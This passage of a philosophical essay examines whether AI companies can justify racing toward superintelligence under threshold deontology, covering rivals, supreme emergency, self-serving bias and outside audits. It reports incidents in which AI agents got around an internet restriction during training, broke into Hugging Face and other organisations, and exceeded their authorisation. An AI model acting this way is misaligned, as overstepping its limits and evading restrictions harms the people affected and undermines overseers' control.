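The post *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* quotes at length the blogger Scott Alexander's description of a similar dispute among people who work on AI safety. Some people think a moral rule forbids helping a company whose product is 80% likely to end the world, even when its rival's product is 90% likely to do so. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll on whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their colleagues. The post argues that such a rule can apply only to people who themselves believe the company is likely to do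 great harm. That seems too lenient, since a man who pulls a trigger without checking whether the gun is loaded is not excused by his confidence that it is empty. The exemption would not help the leaders of AI companies much, because several of them say the danger is serious.

A company can justify endangering the public only if it lowers the overall risk, and showing that the risk would exist without it is not enough. Suppose rivals would cause a 10% chance of catastrophe if the company did not exist, and the company's own systems add one percentage point.

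| Effect of the company on its rivals | Rivals' risk | Company's risk | Total (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| They become slightly more careful | 9.5% | 1% | 10.5% |
| They become much more careful | 8% | 1% | 9% |

The risk exists without the company in every row, but the company makes people safer only in the last one. Even there, it removes two points of risk and adds one, a ratio far below fifty to one. A threshold deontologist could still permit it because everyone is better protected than before. She could not permit it in the second row, where the company makes its rivals more careful but still leaves everyone in more danger.

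To show that it belongs in the last row, a company would need evidence about its competitors as well as itself. It could point to safeguards that rivals would not have adopted without its work. It would also have to show that its releases did not push them to move faster. Carlsmith lists useful things that Anthropic is well placed to do, such as publishing safety research, demonstrating dangerous behaviour in models and supporting regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds that we have to consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. This is a sensible first impression, and he offers it only as that. He also distrusts arguments that depend on Anthropic making sacrifices that would badly damage its business.

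A commenter in the discussion of Samin's posts offers a simpler argument. If the world spends $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, a company that adds similar amounts to both should speed up safety far more than capabilities. Adding $1 billion to each would multiply safety spending by eleven but raise capabilities spending by only 0.5%. However, the commenter gives no source for the figures, and spending is a poor measure of danger because a small company at the frontier can make all its larger rivals move faster.

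The company may also have caused some of the danger from rivals itself. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's researchers helped speed up AI in the past, and he gives Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. And if every company in a race cites the others, each helps create the emergency that the rest use as an excuse.

### Supreme emergency

A company that says its mission reaches the threshold has to show that the danger it would avert is real and near, that its plan has a good enough chance of working, and that nothing less harmful would work. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known attempt to apply such conditions to a real decision. Walzer argued that Britain was justified in bombing German cities early in the Second World War, although this meant deliberately killing civilians, because it faced what he called a supreme emergency. *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil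 and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (Benbaji, 2010) explains that Walzer allowed such killing only as a last resort against an imminent catastrophe, and that he thought a Nazi victory would have been "immeasurably awful". He held that the victims' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden".

Walzer thought the justification was temporary. Once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, Britain had other ways to win, and he condemned the later bombing, which killed far more people. A company that had a justification for racing could lose it in the same way, for example if its rivals fell behind or agreed to stop.

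Disease fits Walzer's conditions poorly. It is near for the people dying of it, but it does not threaten to destroy whole peoples, and medicine has long been reducing it without endangering everyone. The danger from rivals fits better. If their AI might cause a catastrophe within a few years, the danger is near enough.

A company that cites this danger to justify its work also needs a reasonable chance of averting it. Reaching superintelligence first doesn't help if the company can't control what it has built. Carlsmith thinks that neither Anthropic nor anybody else has an adequate plan for this. The best plan he knows of depends on either the problem being easier than it looks or weaker AI systems solving it in time. Under the rule for uncertain rescues, a company has to multiply the harm it hopes to avert by its chance of success. If it has a one in five chance of reaching superintelligence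 first and an even chance of then controlling it, it can count only a tenth of the benefit, but it must count all of the risk it adds.

Walzer's critics disagree about what the exemption rests on. Daniel Statman argues that it can't rest on the number of lives saved. He imagines a small, decent country that can escape extermination by a large, evil one only by using weapons of mass destruction, which would kill more innocent people than the small country has to lose. Most people who accept the exemption would let the small country use the weapons. Statman thinks they are reasoning as if this were self-defence, where a victim may kill any number of attackers. That would also explain why the exemption doesn't cover natural disasters. For example, the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of people. But Statman concludes that the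 self-defence argument fails too, because German children and street cleaners were not responsible for the Nazi threat.

If the exemption depends on self-defence, AI companies can't use it. A farmer in Libya isn't responsible for a rival's AI, so a company that exposes him to a new danger can't claim to be defending itself against him.

Benbaji defends Walzer by arguing that murder is worse when the murderer acts on the belief that his victims have no moral worth. On this view, preventing enough of these murders can outweigh a larger number of deaths that involve no such contempt. This argument would not help a company that fears a rival's carelessness, because accidental deaths don't result from such a belief. It might help a company that fears a genocidal government with advanced AI, but that company would have to name the government and explain how its own product would stop it.

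Walzer also wrote about soldiers and statesmen, who act for a political community and answer to it. An AI company may say it acts for humanity, but it has no basis for that role beyond its own claim.

### Is there a less harmful way?

Carlsmith points out that the problem of rivals has a clear solution in principle, which is for nobody to build superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. If companies could bring that about, Thomson's condition about alternatives would forbid them to race, however much good the winner might do. Walzer called the decision to bomb a wager and thought that even a reasonable chance of another way would oblige a leader to wager differently.

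In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

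These replies weaken the claim about rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are among each other's closest competitors, and if both would rather go slower, neither can treat the other's speed as fixed. In its charter, OpenAI worried about a race without time for safety precautions and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI has also shown that a company can stop for a while. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

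Governments had done much less by early October. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but neither agreed to slow down. A company can therefore truthfully say that nobody has offered it a general halt.

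That does not show that racing is its only option. Bostrom describes a pause that needs no treaty, in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work and resumes when a competitor catches up. He thinks this avoids many of the dangers of a government ban, though he notes that the leaders are now only a few months apart. Carlsmith doubts that Anthropic should stop on its own today, because some competitors would keep going whatever it did. But he thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race and publish its safety research for everyone to use.

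A slowdown might not be a less harmful means, and Bostrom lists many ways in which one could go wrong. It might drive research into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up until progress resumes too fast to control. It might also become a permanent ban, and people would go on dying of diseases that AI could have cured. These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, but some count for less under a constraint, because a company that stops does not kill the people who die of disease while it waits.

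Bostrom still expects a short pause to be most valuable once an AGI-capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. A company that uses his argument to justify its speed now would have to be willing to pause then, even with investors waiting and competitors a few months behind. It would also have to preserve its ability to pause. If it spent the intervening years opposing every limit on the industry, it could not fairly claim that it had no slower option.

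## Can an interested party judge that the threshold has been crossed?

The people who want an exception to a constraint often also decide whether the threshold for it has been crossed. Janik gains nothing by killing the bystander, so we have little reason to distrust him when he says that millions of lives depend on it. But a company that decides its mission justifies endangering the public gets to keep its revenue, its investors and its competitive position.

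A company can conclude that the threshold has been crossed by underestimating the danger or overestimating the good it will do, and modest errors are enough. Suppose the threshold is fifty lives saved for each expected death, and releasing a system would in fact save twenty. If the company estimates half the true danger and twice the true benefit, it will calculate a ratio of eighty to one and go ahead. It can also pick a convenient threshold, since philosophers' arguments leave a wide range open.

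### Judges in their own cases

John Locke described the general problem in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). He imagined people living without a government, where everyone may punish those who break the law of nature. He anticipated and accepted the objection that it is unreasonable for "men to be judges in their own cases", because self-love will make them partial to themselves and their friends. He thought that someone unjust enough to injure his brother would hardly condemn himself for it.

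Later in the same work, Locke says that people without a government lack a "known and indifferent judge", meaning an impartial one. He adds that although the law of nature is plain, people "biased by their interest" tend not to accept that it binds them in their own cases. An AI company could make this mistake just by thinking its own case was exceptional, even if it sincerely believed that endangering people is wrong.

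People can be partial in this way without lying. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, said in a sermon reprinted by Project Canterbury that people "judge quite differently upon any matter relating to themselves". He noticed that they often condemn others for faults they have themselves, and he blamed this on self-ignorance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, drew a stronger conclusion in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that people evolved to seek power in the belief that they will use it for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. If so, they are running on "corrupted hardware", and someone's sense that seizing power is right is weak evidence that it is. That person can't correct the error by examining the situation more carefully, because the bias affects how everything looks to them.

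Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it *would* benefit the tribe. He deliberately says "would" because if the rule covered only cases where cheating *seems* beneficial, people would answer that in their case the benefit is real.

He defends such prohibitions because letting people with our biases make exceptions has bad results, not because he thinks the prohibitions are right in themselves. He says creatures with the opposite bias would need the opposite rule. If they overestimated the harm they did to others whenever they benefited themselves, they might refuse to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen.

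A threshold deontologist can accept this argument without accepting Yudkowsky's consequentialism. She only has to think that an interested person should distrust his own conclusion that enough is at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold has been crossed in one out of every hundred cases where somebody considers claiming that it has. An impartial judge recognises 95% of the real cases and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. When she announces that the threshold has been crossed, she has only a 16% chance of being right, because the false cases far outnumber the real ones. If an interested judge also recognises 95% of the real cases but wrongly accepts 30% of the false ones, he has about a 3% chance of being right.

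A rule with no exceptions would also forbid Janik from saving the eastern seaboard, and Yudkowsky thinks refusing to consider such cases is a dodge. But the rule is much more plausible for someone who stands to gain from the exception and has time to ask somebody else. How much more plausible depends on how strongly self-interest biases judgment, which psychologists and economists have tried to measure.

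### Honest bias

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe experiments in which they and their colleagues randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same case materials and predicted how much a judge had awarded based on those materials. The plaintiffs' average prediction was almost twice the defendants'. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

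In another experiment, 98 business students formed 49 pairs and negotiated over a claim for $100,000. Before negotiating, they guessed the judge's award, which was $30,560, and earned a reward if they came close. Because this gave them good reason to report what they really believed, their errors look like honest bias. In the pairs given no special instructions, plaintiffs expected about $22,000 more than defendants did, and 65% of the pairs settled. The researchers asked students in the other pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap in those pairs was less than $5,000, and 96% settled.

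Simply warning people about self-serving bias had not worked in the researchers' earlier experiments. People who knew about it expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. An AI company's staff could likewise know about the bias and still have it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether professionals do any better. (This is Don Moore, not the Michael Moore who defended threshold deontology.) They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the rules did not settle how a company should report its finances. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The experiment can't show whether the auditors'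 beliefs had changed or only what they were willing to approve.

A second experiment separated the two. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned extra money if it was close to the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but their average valuation was $4.2 million below the experts'.

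The agents' private valuations did not clearly depend on whether they received a flat fee, a share of the outcome or a chance of future work. With only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money. Still, working for one side seems to have been enough to bias them. A company's researchers may therefore be partial even if they own no shares and joined only because they believe in its mission. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

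### Convenient excuses

People can also favour themselves without getting any facts wrong. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) asked a hundred students how large a donation to the American Red Cross they valued as much as $10 for themselves, then had them value a chance of making that donation. When they were choosing between two donations, a 5% risk that the charity would get nothing lowered the value they put on the donation by 8%. When the alternative was money for themselves, the same risk lowered it by 32%. The students knew the exact odds and had nobody to deceive. They seem to have used the risk as an excuse to keep the money.

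This finding has only partly held up. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the experiment with a children's hospital as the charity. Across all the odds they tested, having their own money at stake lowered participants' valuations of a risky donation by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 9.8 in Exley's experiment. They could not reproduce her other main result, that people play down the risk when a gamble would pay them instead of the charity.

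Ahumada and colleagues fully reproduced Dana and colleagues' finding that people act more selfishly when they can avoid learning how their choices affect others. They also found that people who made excuses in one experiment were no more likely than others to make them in another. So it may be hard for a company to avoid the problem by hiring people who don't make excuses.

An AI company can make similar excuses. It can say that a pause might achieve nothing because rivals would carry on, which may well be true. But this is a risk that a sacrifice will do others no good, and Exley's students gave such risks extra weight when it suited them. A company could also decline to run a test whose result might oblige it to stop.

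Paid advice can involve both sincere error and dishonesty. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023), which builds on earlier work by Gneezy and colleagues, reports experiments in which 8,923 advisers each recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B was equally likely to have an 80% or a 40% chance of paying $2. Each adviser saw one random draw from product B and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried a commission.

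If the draw paid nothing, B was probably the bad version. Its expected payment was then $1.00, compared with $1.20 for A, so an adviser with a 15-cent commission on B had to choose between the commission and her client's interests. When the researchers set the order in which advisers saw the information, those who saw the draw before learning about their commission gave better advice.

When advisers could choose whether to see the draw or the commission first, 30% were willing to pay to see the draw first and 41% to see the commission first. Among advisers who faced a conflict of interest and got the order they wanted, those who had chosen to see the commission first recommended the product that paid the commission about 20 percentage points more often than those who had chosen to see the draw first. This gap disappeared among advisers who did not get the order they wanted, so it was not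 due only to how honest the advisers were to begin with.

The advisers' beliefs had also shifted, because they gave less weight to a draw that conflicted with their commission, so some of the bad advice was partly sincere. But an adviser who pays to learn her commission first seems to be making it easier to deceive herself, and some advisers probably took the commission knowing that the other product was better.

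These experiments involved small sums, and no participant's life depended on being right. An AI company's executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, which gives them a far stronger reason to be accurate than a few dollars gave Moore's agents. But paying the litigants and agents to be accurate did not make them impartial. The litigants also had a shared file of evidence and a judge's decision to predict, whereas AI developers have no past extinctions to learn from. So the experiments give us good reason to expect the companies' judgements to be biased, but we can't use them to estimate by how much.

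### What the companies have done

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), apparently because pausing unilaterally does little good when a close rival will carry on. The policy instead relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

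This is a version of the claim about rivals, and it may be correct. But a pledge to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company most, which is when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic gave up the pledge in those cases, and it decides for itself whether its lead is significant. An unbiased company could have made the same change for the same stated reason, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic is biased. But it does show that a promise the company can rewrite gives the public little protection.

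Anthropic has since halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government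 websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI was still trying to raise money at the time.

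We should give more credit to a judgement that goes against the judge's own interests, and OpenAI's decisions deserve some. They show that a leading company can hold back a product even when the delay is expensive. But OpenAI acted after its agents had already misbehaved, and another break-in could also have cost its investors a great deal. A harder test would be a model that might be dangerous but had done nothing alarming, because the company could then easily interpret the evidence in its own favour. OpenAI will also decide for itself when it is confident enough to resume.

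### Correcting for bias

One remedy is to make interested judges meet a higher threshold. If a company tends to underestimate the danger by half and overestimate the benefit by a factor of two, its calculated ratio of benefit to danger will be four times too high. It should then have to show that it would save 200 lives for each expected death, instead of 50. The highest risk of extinction it could justify in order to avert extinction from another cause would fall from 2% to 0.5%.

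But nobody knows how large the correction should be. The litigants read the same case file and still disagreed by a factor of two, and published estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more. A higher threshold also doesn't protect against deceit, because a company that expects regulators to divide its estimates by four can first multiply them by four.

Companies can reduce honest bias themselves. They could ask the people who want to release a model to write down the best reasons against it, as Babcock and colleagues did with their litigants. They could also set the standards for release before they know how much money the model would make, as some advisers chose to see the draw before learning their commission. These steps take little effort and might improve decisions. But outsiders would still have to take the company's word that it had followed these steps, and the company could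 change its standards later.

Another remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a release would lower some other risk of extinction by one percentage point, but the evidence doesn't show whether the release itself would add a risk of 0.001% or 1%. Under a fifty-to-one rule, the release would have to lower the other risk by at least 0.05 points if the lower estimate is right, and by at least 50 points if the higher one is. The release therefore goes ahead if critics have to prove the danger, but not if the developer has to prove that the danger is small. Steigleder's right against risk also puts the burden on the developer.

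This burden of proof would amount to a ban on new technology, as companies may object, if it required certainty about safety, which nobody can provide. A developer could instead have to show that its risk was very probably below some figure, using evidence that other experts could check. A developer that can't show this doesn't know whether it has met the threshold, and it would be hard to justify endangering everyone in the hope that it has. But the burden does little if the company also decides whether it has met it.

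### Outside evaluators and audits

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which is an improvement on judging alone. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much outsiders can find out, but OpenAI had invited them. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to see its models and hopes to be invited back is in a similar position to an auditor who hopes to keep a client.

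Professional distance may not be enough to prevent bias. In Moore and colleagues' third experiment, all the agents received a flat fee, and some never met their clients. The private valuations of those who never met their clients seemed less biased than the others', but the difference was not statistically significant. It would be safer if someone other than the company chose and paid the evaluators and guaranteed their access even if their findings were unwelcome. The evaluators could also assess a model before hearing the company's conclusion.

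Companies also cannot solve the problem just by disclosing such conflicts. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that the American audit reforms of 2002 would not cure auditors' bias. They thought that investors cannot accurately allow for a conflict of interest that an auditor discloses, and that disclosing it could even make the auditor more biased. They also expected little from stricter accounting standards, because very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement. An estimate of extinction risk involves far more ambiguity than a set of accounts.

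Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further by making audits a legal duty, so a company can't withdraw from them when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge. The outside audits in September's White House accord are voluntary.

Public companies had to have their finances audited long before the scandals that led to the 2002 reforms, so a legal duty to be audited is not sufficient. What auditors check matters just as much. If they only confirm that a company has followed its own safety policy, they may approve a release that is far from meeting the moral threshold. An auditor who does check against that threshold still needs a way to stop the release, or a regulator who will act on the report.

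### Who else could decide?

Locke's remedy was government, and there is a strong case for letting the public decide whether to run a risk that everyone would bear. Voters and their representatives would share in the dangers and benefits of AI, while a company keeps much of the profit and imposes most of the risk on other people. A public body can also demand evidence from all the companies, and so judge whether a rival is as close or as careless as one of them claims.

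But governments have interests too. They want economic growth, tax revenue and military power, and may fear a foreign rival as much as any company does. Locke raised a version of this problem when he pointed out that absolute monarchs are only men, so a ruler who judges his own case is no improvement on the state of nature. Even a democratic government answers only to its own voters, who may be willing to endanger people in other countries for benefits that would go mostly to themselves.

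This is a reason to require several judges with different interests to agree. Take the interested judge described earlier, who wrongly accepts 30% of the false cases. Suppose his company may go ahead only if an outside evaluator and a public body also approve, and each wrongly accepts 10%. If all three recognise 95% of the real cases and make their mistakes independently, they will together approve only 0.3% of the false ones. The chance that an approved case is genuine rises from about 3% to 74%. In practice their mistakes would not be independent, because the evaluator and the public body would rely on much of the same information from the company. They would also reject about 14% of the real cases. That is a serious drawback, but a threshold deontologist should be readier to accept it than a consequentialist, since she thinks it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them.

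### Insiders, critics and the truth

An AI company can be the main witness on whether the threshold has been crossed while someone else makes the decision. Courts work this way. The judge decides after hearing the parties and their experts, who usually know far more about the facts than the judge does. Companies can fairly say that they know their systems better than anyone else and that an ignorant judge may do worse than a biased one, but their testimony can inform a judge who has no stake in the outcome.

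Statements by insiders against their own company's interests are especially valuable. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a high estimate of the risk of extinction, we can't easily dismiss it as an attempt to justify the company's work. The example is imperfect because a company can also attract investors by describing its product as powerful enough to be dangerous.

Critics have interests as well. Some have built careers on warning about AI, and others work for competitors or raise money from frightened donors. They may find it as hard to admit a false alarm as a company does to admit a danger. In Moore's experiment, the buyers' agents were at least as far from the experts' valuation as the sellers' agents. We should therefore discount both sides' estimates, and the critics should not have the final say either. But the critics are not asking for permission to endanger anybody. If they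 win the argument by exaggerating, people may have to wait longer for a cure, and many could die as a result, but this would not infringe the constraint against killing.

A company with trillions of dollars at stake may be biased and could still be correct that its work will save far more people than it endangers. A critic has to find a mistake in the company's estimates or reasoning to refute this judgement. But the company needs more than a conclusion that might be true, because it is asking other people to bear the risk on the strength of its judgement. If its evidence is good, it should be able to convince someone who gains nothing from the answer.

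In an emergency, when there is no time to get somebody else's judgment first, the legal defence of necessity lets a person act and has a court decide afterwards whether she was justified. Janik could rely on something like it. AI companies plan their models months or years ahead, so they have time to submit their case to somebody else. If they were wrong about the risk of extinction, no court would exist to review their decision afterwards.
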